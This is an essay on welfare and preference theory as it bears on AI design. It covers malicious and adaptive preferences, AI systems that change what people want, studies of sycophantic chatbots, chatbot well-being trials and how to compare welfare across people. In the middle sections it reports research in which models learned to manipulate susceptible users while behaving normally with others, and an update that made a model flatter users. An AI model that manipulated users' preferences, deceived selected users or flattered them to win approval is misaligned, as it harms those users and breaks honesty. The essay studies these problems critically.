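Ronald Dworkin distinguished "personal" preferences, which are about one's own share of goods and opportunities, from "external" preferences, which are about other people's shares. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, swimmers benefit from the admirers' preferences as well as their own. Other residents want the pool because they think theatre is immoral, and counting their wishes makes theatregoers lose out because other people disapprove of how they live.

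Malicious preferences are external preferences for someone else to do badly. Suppose the saxophonist has stopped playing and the town is considering whether to humiliate the saxophonist in public. The saxophonist would lose 50, and each of the thousand neighbours would gain 0.06 from enjoying it. These are the figures from the original case with the signs reversed, so humiliating the saxophonist now produces a net gain in the plain sum, with 60 gained and 50 lost.

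The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up people's preferences but thought this sort of result absurd. *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the people who hold these preferences are fully informed and have thought carefully. Harsanyi argues that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". For reasons unrelated to malice, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* also disregards "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash again or a taste that someone has only talked themselves into.

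Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about AI that learns what people want, puts several of these motives into one formula. If A is Alice's own well-being and B is Bob's, then

Alice's overall happiness = A + cB − e(B − A) + p(A − B)

where c is how much she cares about Bob, e is her envy and p is her pride. A sadist has a negative c. Collecting the terms gives Bob's well-being a weight of c − e − p. If c is 0.2, e is 0.2 and p is 0.1, that weight is −0.1, so Alice is happier when Bob does worse even though she cares about him. Russell thinks designers can justifiably have an AI give sadism no weight. Envy and pride are harder for him to dismiss, although they have the same mathematical effect, because so much ordinary self-esteem depends on comparisons with others. Harsanyi's blanket exclusion of envy looks too quick for that reason. An AI that ignored envy entirely would also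 ignore the real misery of someone whose neighbours all get richer.

Hedonists have more trouble excluding malice. The crowd's enjoyment is still enjoyment, so on the face of it a hedonist must add the 60 and allow the humiliation. Ng, a hedonist about welfare, says that what people feel about an event counts in judging it. In 1961 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant delights in the false belief that others are in torment, and he thought that the delight made this universe better. He suggested that we feel disgust at this because we live in a world where sadists do harm.

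Smart's case is persuasive because it has no victim, unlike the saxophonist's. A hedonist can add that public humiliations frighten people and make crowds crueller, and these harms will usually outweigh the crowd's pleasure, but not if the crowd is large enough. Feldman, the attitudinal hedonist, has proposed counting a pleasure for less when its object doesn't deserve it. That would solve the problem, but it would mean no longer measuring pleasure by amount alone.

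### Whether a filter smuggles in morality

Rights could protect the saxophonist by ruling out the humiliation whatever the crowd wants. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, would instead leave some preferences out of the sum. On his view, a town insults the saxophonist by counting the crowd's enjoyment in favour of the event, even if a right then stops it.

The obvious objection to laundering preferences is that preference theory was supposed to spare designers from judging what people ought to want. Goodin replies that people's own preferences often justify the laundering. An addict may wish to be rid of a craving, and people may agree to give up their wishes about each other's lives if everyone else does the same. More ambitiously, he argues that sadists want to humiliate people whom society respects, since otherwise they could satisfy themselves by kicking a dog, and so they are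 committed to wanting society to uphold their victims' dignity. This last argument is unconvincing, because a sadist can want everyone to respect the victim except while the sadist is humiliating them. Goodin concedes that such arguments may not justify ignoring every preference a decent society would want to ignore.

A better reply is that the objection depends on confusing what is good for someone with what should count in a decision about everyone. Preference theory is neutral only about what is good for a person, so a preference theorist can accept that the humiliation would benefit the crowd and still give that benefit no weight. Giving it no weight is a moral judgement, but so is counting everyone's gains equally, and nobody can combine different people's welfare without making some such judgement.

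The designer still has to decide which preferences to count, and Harsanyi admitted that he had no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Counting only self-regarding preferences avoids some of the difficulty, because it excludes kind and malicious preferences alike, without the designer having to judge which are wicked. But suppose a neighbour can't relax when the saxophonist plays, and only because the saxophonist is a foreigner. The neighbour's wish for a quiet evening is personal, but it exists because of an external preference. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) has a section on such personal preferences. To exclude them, the AI has to investigate why people dislike noise, but including them gives prejudiced people quieter evenings than tolerant ones.

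### People who have learned to want little

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster points out in *Sour Grapes* that a government that relied on the fox's preferences would count it as no loss to keep the grapes from him, and the same would be true of an AI. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people come to want only what is available to them.

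Amartya Sen cites a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows in India were especially deprived at the time. The survey measured reported health rather than preferences, but Sen thought that wants and satisfaction adjust to deprivation in the same way. If years of being moved on by the police had cut the saxophonist's recorded wish to play from 50 to 5, 84 neighbours would be enough to outweigh it, instead of 834. A plain sum therefore gives less weight to people whose wants have shrunk because of deprivation.

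Some changes of this kind are not suspect, because people also change their minds when they learn something. Elster's test is whether the change reverses when the circumstances do. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he would prefer the countryside again after living there for a while, he has probably just adapted to wherever he is, while still preferring the city would suggest that he has learned something. The test is imperfect, because addictions can be irreversible too, but it suggests letting people try the alternatives before counting their preferences. Elster worried that people who spent every second year somewhere new would choose with better information but have less character.

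Elster also asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good if it made people's wants grow faster than their ability to satisfy them. Judged by the total satisfaction of wants, it could count as a loss even if people had more of everything. Friedrich Engels thought it was still worthwhile because it woke people from apathy, but someone who counts only satisfaction can't use that argument.

Martha Nussbaum's solution, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is to judge people's situations by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not they complain. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala and accepted that men there earned more. Nussbaum's critics reply that this approach is condescending towards people who have sensibly accepted a hard life. Elster's distinction helps here, because he objects only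 to changes in preference that happen without the person noticing, and not to deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. But an AI would see a modest request in both cases, so it seems safer to offer more and see whether the person takes it than to decide for them that they want it.

### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI that maximises satisfied preferences can raise its score by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what is easy to give. If the AI in the square could persuade the saxophonist to want to practise through headphones just as strongly, it would gain the saxophonist's 50 without the neighbours' loss of 60. It would need no ill will to do this, because the sum counts both kinds of satisfaction equally. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms that maximise clicks have the same incentive, because users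 are easier to supply once their tastes become predictable.

Standard training represents a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a formal model in which this function can change, partly in response to what the AI does. They define influence as any departure from how the function would have changed if the AI had done nothing.

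In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea, so the first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. Over ten steps the AI's total score is −100 + 900 = 800, and changing Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone whenever there are more than two steps. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person can change only once. If the best long-run average score after the change exceeds the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

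The designer could score outcomes by the preferences of a different version of Bob, or of someone else. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find a fault in each.

| Whose evaluation the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. |
| The person's at the end | The same, and now a single step is enough to make it pay. |
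| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to old views. It pushes a man to become a poet because he once wanted to, and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it. |
| What the person would have thought without the AI | The AI can't help people develop better views, and can still change them for the worse. |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the AI leaves their views on their natural course | The AI often can't do anything at all. |
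| The person's at the next step only | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later. |
| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose the version. |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies. |

The mathematics doesn't determine which changes are objectionable. With the same numbers, Bob could be a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the rest, and most parents would think the AI had done well. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that telling a different story about the same model can make the influence look desirable.

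In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether real systems learn to do this. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. The experiment involved no real people, and getting good ratings isn't the same as permanently changing what someone wants. But it does show that a system can find an easy way to get a high score without being shown how.

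Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to leave room for people's values to change through exploration and reflection, but not to manipulate them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal with a similar aim. In it, Edelman and colleagues want AI to follow values that come with reasons, because preferences alone may result from addiction, manipulation or unequal power. Both proposals seem right but incomplete, because someone must still decide which influences count as manipulation.

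### Whether a new desire makes up for an old one

Suppose the AI changes someone's desires and then satisfies the new ones completely. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would make him forget his love for his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and leave him wanting only things like television and mindless work. He would then get more of what he wanted. If only total satisfaction counts, and his old desires would have brought 100 units of it while the new ones bring 150, he should take the pill.

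In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules argues that the pill would be worse for Arneson if he prefers to keep his attachments. People can be wrong about their own good, for instance when they ignore what they will want in old age. Those wants will arise anyway, whereas Arneson will have the desire for television only if he takes the pill, so refusing it leaves nobody with an unmet desire. On this "preference-affecting" view, satisfying a desire that someone has is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it is not good in itself. Arneson therefore loses 100 by taking the pill and gains nothing.

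A hedonist will say that this begs the question, because the person who wakes up after the pill really does enjoy life more. The view also awkwardly implies that the love of music created by the piano lessons can't count in their favour if the child would never otherwise have wanted to play. The lessons would have to be worthwhile for some other reason. St. Jules considers a compromise in which new desires count but can replace old ones only if the gain is large enough, and rejects it as still imposing too much on people. The compromise looks more plausible than the strict view, because it can allow for piano lessons and still forbid swapping someone's marriage for slightly more enjoyable television. Designers would still have to choose the threshold, and they will face the same choice on a larger scale if they can create new beings with preferences that are easy to satisfy.

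## When people's choices and their welfare come apart

An AI that has to act on people's preferences can only infer them from outward signs, such as what people choose, how long they stay, what they ask for, how they rate an answer and how happy they say they are. Different signals suit different theories of welfare.

| Signal | In the square | Theory it serves best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
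| Choices | The saxophonist turns up every evening. | Preference theory, if actual preferences count | Habit, pressure, a lack of alternatives |
| Time spent | A passer-by stays for twenty minutes. | None very well, though it is weak evidence of wanting to stay | Whether the passer-by enjoyed it or was glad afterwards |
| Stated wishes | A neighbour asks for two quiet evenings a week. | Preference theory, especially if global or informed preferences count | Anything the neighbour hasn't thought about |
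| Ratings | A listener gives tonight's concert four stars. | Hedonism, if the question is about enjoyment | Later effects, and effects on other people |
| Reported happiness | Residents say how happy they felt last week. | Hedonism | Anything people value apart from feeling happy |

An objective-list theorist would learn little directly from any of these records and would want others, such as how much people sleep or how often they see friends. A survey question about satisfaction with life as a whole is closer to preference theory than a question about feelings, because people answer it by judging their lives by their own standards.

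Data on people's choices is easy to collect but hard to interpret. As Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment*, someone who puts work before relationships makes the same observable choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. This would matter less if choices and other signals of welfare usually agreed, and researchers have tested whether several pairs of these signals do.

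### Choices and expected happiness

Economists often use happiness surveys as a stand-in for what people would choose. That works only if people choose what they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues presented hypothetical decisions to 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample of 1,000 American adults and 633 Cornell students. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allows about six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

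The two answers agreed 83% of the time, but the disagreements were lopsided. In Denver, 12% of patients thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% said the reverse. Among the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, the figures were 23% and 1%. There was the same lean towards money in all seven decisions that set it against something else, such as a shorter commute or living near friends.

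An AI that treated choices as a measure of happiness would therefore be right most of the time, but its errors would tend in one direction, so more data wouldn't average them out. It would keep recommending the better-paid job to people who expect to be less happy in it.

Whether those people are making a mistake depends on the theory of welfare. The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the eleven others raised this to 41%. Of the eleven, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. A hedonist could call it a mistake to give up happiness for status, at least if nobody else becomes happier as a result. A preference theorist needn't call it a mistake, and an objective-list theorist would probably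 defend giving up happiness for purpose but not for status. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* also raises the question of whether such choices are mistakes or scientists have misread what people want.

Benjamin and colleagues measured the happiness people predicted, which may differ from what they would have felt, since nobody in the study took a job. Asking the same people about both their choices and their predicted happiness may also have exaggerated the gap. The average difference between the two was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each. Wording also made a difference in Denver, where choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for either of two questions about happiness. One would expect this if people consider more than their feelings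 when they judge their lives as a whole.

### Attention and stated wishes

Social media companies rank posts mainly by what users do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the algorithm's selections with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

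Overall, users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary), but they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. The political tweets it picked also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to whether users wanted what they saw, especially when it was about politics.

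One remedy is to rank tweets by what readers say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed both tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. A feed can give people what they ask for without becoming any fairer to those they dislike, which is the problem of external preferences again.

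The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement algorithm. A real platform would have more to choose from, so it might find civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. And because the audit covered feeds at one point in time, it can't show whether either ranking improves anyone's life over months of use.

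### Approval

Ratings can be a poor guide to people's welfare, even though people give them more deliberately than they give their attention. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after starting to release it. The company explained in early May that the update had made the model too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and thought this had weakened the training signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

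The episode is a clear case of users approving of behavior that OpenAI considered contrary to their interests. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its account included no measurements of how the flattery affected anyone.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured some of the effects of sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, people read an invented quarrel and an AI's reply to it. In the second, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI, and the researchers randomly gave some of them a sycophantic AI, which told users they had acted well.

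| Compared with a non-sycophantic AI | Invented quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the flattering chatbot. The other rows concern someone who doesn't rate the responses. Suppose a neighbour has shouted at the saxophonist and asks a chatbot whether that was reasonable. If it replies that anyone would have done the same, the neighbour may give it a thumbs-up, and the saxophonist is less likely to get an apology. But Cheng and colleagues recorded only what people intended just after one conversation, so nobody knows how many apologies people failed to make.

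Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. By the end of that study, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Yet when people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, although they didn't think its advice was better.

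### Loneliness and longer use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of chatbot use over several weeks, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

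People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they were at the start. The researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Someone having a bad month might have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly across all participants, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the fall. The random assignment does support narrower findings. For example, at a given amount of use, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

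In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguished liking an AI from wanting more of it, which a developer could easily confuse. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it act warmer and more interested in a relationship, or colder and more formal. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

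People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The warm versions also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For them, the AI is a little like Parfit's addictive drug, and their extra conversations would count as a benefit if we simply added up satisfied desires.

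Warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with cold ones. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of using one rather than none. Kirk and colleagues also compared the month of use with a single conversation, but they hadn't assigned people to those two groups at random. Their most useful result for developers, who usually collect preferences in single conversations, is that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm AI a month later.

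In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also saw more people face to face, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

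Their emotional state and general well-being didn't measurably change. A hedonist might therefore conclude that two weeks without AI did little for them beyond relieving some loneliness. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship could see a clearer gain, because they spent more time with others. On a preference theory, whether they benefited depends largely on whether they wanted company or just wanted the task done.

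Everyone in this trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who depend on it more. Participants also knew which group they were in. A fifth of them dropped out before the end, including 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can recover the answers of people who left. They also found that the benefit didn't depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, which is some reason not to read the link between time and loneliness in the OpenAI trial as simple cause and effect.

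Chatbots did better in other trials. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, the app improved positive feelings but had no detectable effect on negative ones. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness for a while, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer helped more than the chatbot did, though the human pairs had briefly met in person first. These results don't contradict the less favourable ones, because an app that researchers design to improve well-being is a different product from one that a company tunes for approval.

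People's choices also depend on what they have already tried. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues also report a similar shift among 981 people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT over 28 days. These people appear to be the participants in the OpenAI trial, so this result is not an independent confirmation. A developer who saw demand for AI support rising would need to know how much of that demand the product had created.

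### What two developers ask of their models

Developers have started to write down how their models should handle these conflicts. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and the table describes the version in effect at the end of 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Theory of welfare behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
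| Immediate wishes | Claude should work out what a person is asking for and the goal behind it, reading the request neither too literally nor too liberally. | The assistant should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. | Preference theory |
| Long-term well-being | Claude should give weight to a person's long-term flourishing. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. | The assistant should push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, judged partly by their long-term goals. It shouldn't flatter. | Mostly informed or global preferences, with "flourishing" closer to an objective list |
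| Other relationships | Claude can give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it. | The assistant shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. | Objective-list theory, or a prediction about what makes people happy |
| Autonomy | Claude should respect decisions that are a person's own to make. If a legal activity endangers only that person, it should generally lean towards their freedom to choose. | After raising a concern, the assistant should respect the user's final decision, within safety limits. | None needed, since this is about who decides |
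| Harm to others | Claude should weigh benefits against harms to people outside the conversation, and a few things are forbidden whatever the benefit. | Safety rules can override what the user wants. | None, since this is about whose welfare counts |

Neither company asks its model to make users feel as good as possible. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. The constitution doesn't justify this aim by saying it produces more happiness in the long run, though a hedonist could accept it for that reason.

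The passages on long-term interests combine two theories that can conflict. Suppose someone, after careful thought, prefers a chatbot's company to other people's. Claude should accept this preference if the test is what a person would endorse on reflection, but it should still encourage them to see people if genuine human connection is part of flourishing. The Model Spec has the same tension between a user's own long-term goals and its rule about isolation. A model can often avoid the conflict by mentioning other people and then dropping the subject, much as a tactful friend would.

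The two companies write in different styles, but both let adults take risks with their own lives, and both make exceptions, most obviously for suicide and self-harm. These exceptions go against what the person wants at that moment, though perhaps not against what they would want later. The documents are statements of intent, so they can't show how reliably a model follows them or whether its users are better off as a result.

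### Paternalism and impulse

Developers risk serving users' impulses if they go by what users want now, and risk paternalism if they go by users' long-term good. Edelman and colleagues criticize apps that serve impulses by treating compulsive scrolling as a wish to scroll. Paternalism is hard to avoid because correcting people's preferences requires a standard from outside those preferences.

Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to choose an AI's goals. They call this "consented guidance", as distinct from the "technocratic imposition" of goals that somebody else has set. Some users could then choose an AI that simply does what they ask, and others one that holds them to their plans. This works well for a saxophonist who asks an AI to nag them about practising scales. It does less for people who never change a default setting, because the developer has effectively chosen for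 them. Using AI support has also been found to make people more likely to choose it again, which suggests that the default may partly produce their consent.

The trials don't justify much paternalism. Their average effects on well-being were small or undetectable, most lasted only a few weeks, and they provide little evidence about the vulnerable minority who might suffer serious harm. A company that overrode adults' choices on this evidence would take away something people value to prevent a harm that may not occur.

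The evidence better supports changing the signals that developers train on. If people rate a warm AI highly on the first day and lower after a month, a developer can give more weight to the later ratings without deciding what is good for anyone. People who have got used to being lonely and no longer mind remain a problem for this and any other method based on what people report.

The people who preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood are a harder case. An AI that refuses to flatter them withholds something they want. A preference theorist could reply that they might not want it if they knew it could make their friends seem less satisfying. Some would probably want it anyway, and the AI would then have to choose between respecting their preference and promoting what is good for them.

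The objection to paternalism is much weaker when somebody else is harmed. The neighbour who shouted at the saxophonist may be entitled to flattery that harms nobody else, but the saxophonist also has a claim to an apology. To weigh these claims, an AI would have to compare how much the apology would benefit the saxophonist with how much the reassurance would benefit the neighbour, and it can't learn this from the neighbour's thumbs-up.

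## Putting different people's welfare on one scale

The figures for the town square assumed that everyone's welfare was already on the same scale. An AI that learns about people from their choices starts with a separate scale for each person. Adding the saxophonist's 50 to a neighbour's −0.06 then makes no more sense than adding a price in yen to a price in pounds. Even Bentham had doubts about adding different people's welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with his remark that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

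Welfare comparisons between people can be of levels or of units, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example of each. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is a comparison of levels. The gap between those two was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't, which is a comparison of units. An AI needs only unit comparisons to add up gains and losses. It needs level comparisons too if, as on Voorhoeve's account, being worse off strengthens a person's claim.

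### What choices among gambles reveal

A record of someone's preferences only ranks the options. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from preferences by including gambles. Suppose the AI assigns 0 to the worst life the town could offer the saxophonist and 1 to the best. It then offers the saxophonist a choice between a guaranteed life with evenings playing in the square and a gamble that gives the best life with probability *p* and the worst life otherwise. If the saxophonist is indifferent when *p* is 0.95, the life with playing gets 0.95. If the life without playing gets 0.05 by the same method, playing is worth the difference, 0.9.

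The method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. They regard any middling outcome as exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one. Their preference between two gambles also stays the same when a third outcome is mixed into both with the same probability. Such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

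The labels 0 and 1 were arbitrary, though. If *u* describes a person's choices, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Changing *b* moves the zero but doesn't affect anyone's gains and losses. Changing *a* rescales them, which can change the AI's decision. If the AI multiplies all the saxophonist's numbers by ten, the original total of −10 becomes 500 − 60 = +440. The AI now allows the music, although the saxophonist would make the same choices as before.

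Theorists also disagree about whether these numbers measure welfare even within one life. A cautious saxophonist might refuse to give up a decent life for anything less than a 95% chance of the best one, simply from dislike of risk. In a companion paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) list Amartya Sen and John Weymark among those who dispute the inference from preferences over gambles to welfare, and John Broome among those who defend it.

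### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that economic science should exclude comparisons between people's satisfaction, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction and so no evidence about behaviour can show whose is greater. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable, in effect multiplying his own welfare numbers by ten. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but couldn't see how anyone would prove him wrong.

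Robbins's position was milder than its reputation. An article in Mises Wire points out that he regarded comparisons of different people's welfare as value judgements rather than as meaningless, and was willing to make them in politics.

Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies with an extreme case. Most people would agree that your preference for an ant bite over being put in a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's preference for avoiding an ant bite. Ordinary comparisons are harder to make in practice, but that doesn't make them impossible in principle. Greaves and Lederman add that economists who try to avoid such comparisons tend to make them anyway. Some recommend any policy whose winners could afford to compensate its losers, even if they never do. This amounts to assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to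 a rich person as to a poor one.

The AI in the square can't avoid the problem either, because somebody loses whether it allows the music or forbids it. But Ng's example doesn't show that the AI can make the comparison it needs. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model in which comparisons are rough and sometimes give no answer. Suppose the AI can only estimate that each neighbour loses between 0.03 and 0.12 on the saxophonist's scale. With 100 neighbours, the total loss is between 3 and 12, less than the saxophonist's 50. With 1,000, it is between 30 and 120, and the AI can't tell which option is better. Robbins's doubt therefore matters little when one person has vastly more at stake than another, but it becomes serious when the AI adds up a thousand small losses, because the errors in estimating them can add up too.

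### Equal ranges

One way to build a common scale is to give everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Economists call this the zero-one rule, or range normalisation. Suppose playing is worth 0.9 of the saxophonist's range, and quiet is worth 0.0005 of each neighbour's. With 1,000 neighbours, the total is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the AI allows the music, which it would forbid under the hedonic sum. It would take more than 1,800 neighbours to outweigh the playing, instead of 834.

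The two sums give different results because the hedonic figures imply that the neighbours have wider ranges. If a loss of 0.06 is 0.0005 of a neighbour's range, that range is 120 units wide, while the saxophonist's is about 56. Making the ranges equal therefore cuts the neighbours' losses by more than half relative to the saxophonist's gain.

The result also depends on which outcomes set the range.

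| Outcomes that set each person's range | Saxophonist's gain | Each neighbour's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only music or silence in the square | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1,000 = −999 |
| Every life the town could offer them | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| The same lives, and torture as well | 0.09 | 0.00025 | 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 |

If the AI considers only the options before it, everyone has a full unit at stake and the rule becomes a majority vote. Greaves and Lederman object that Kate may care far more than John about ice-cream flavours, yet the rule would count them equally whenever flavours were the only options. Majority votes can also produce cycles. If three people rank three timetables ABC, BCA and CAB, the AI will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, by two to one each time. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill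 and Ord, 2020) shows that any such statistical method can produce cycles if it resets the scales for each decision.

Using a wider set of outcomes avoids the circles, but someone has to decide how wide the set should be. The last row shows a case where including torture makes the saxophonist's range ten times as wide but only doubles each neighbour's, perhaps because the neighbours' worst lives were already dreadful. This difference is enough to forbid the music again. Greaves and Lederman doubt that "all possible outcomes" has sharp enough boundaries to settle such cases.

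Giving everyone's welfare the same range can be implausible even when the boundaries are clear. Tomasik imagines a being whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. Under this rule, the extra cookie counts as much as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture for someone else.

### Equal variance

Sen argued in 1970 that other rules are just as even-handed. For example, a rule could score each person's worst outcome 0 and make that person's scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to choose between such rules by asking which gives everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss cases where one person is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for a group of people.

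Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no influence on the total. The further a person's numbers are from being all the same, the more influence that person has. If straight-line distance is the right way to measure this, a person's influence is proportional to the standard deviation of their numbers. Giving everyone equal influence then means rescaling each person's numbers to have the same standard deviation, or equivalently the same variance.

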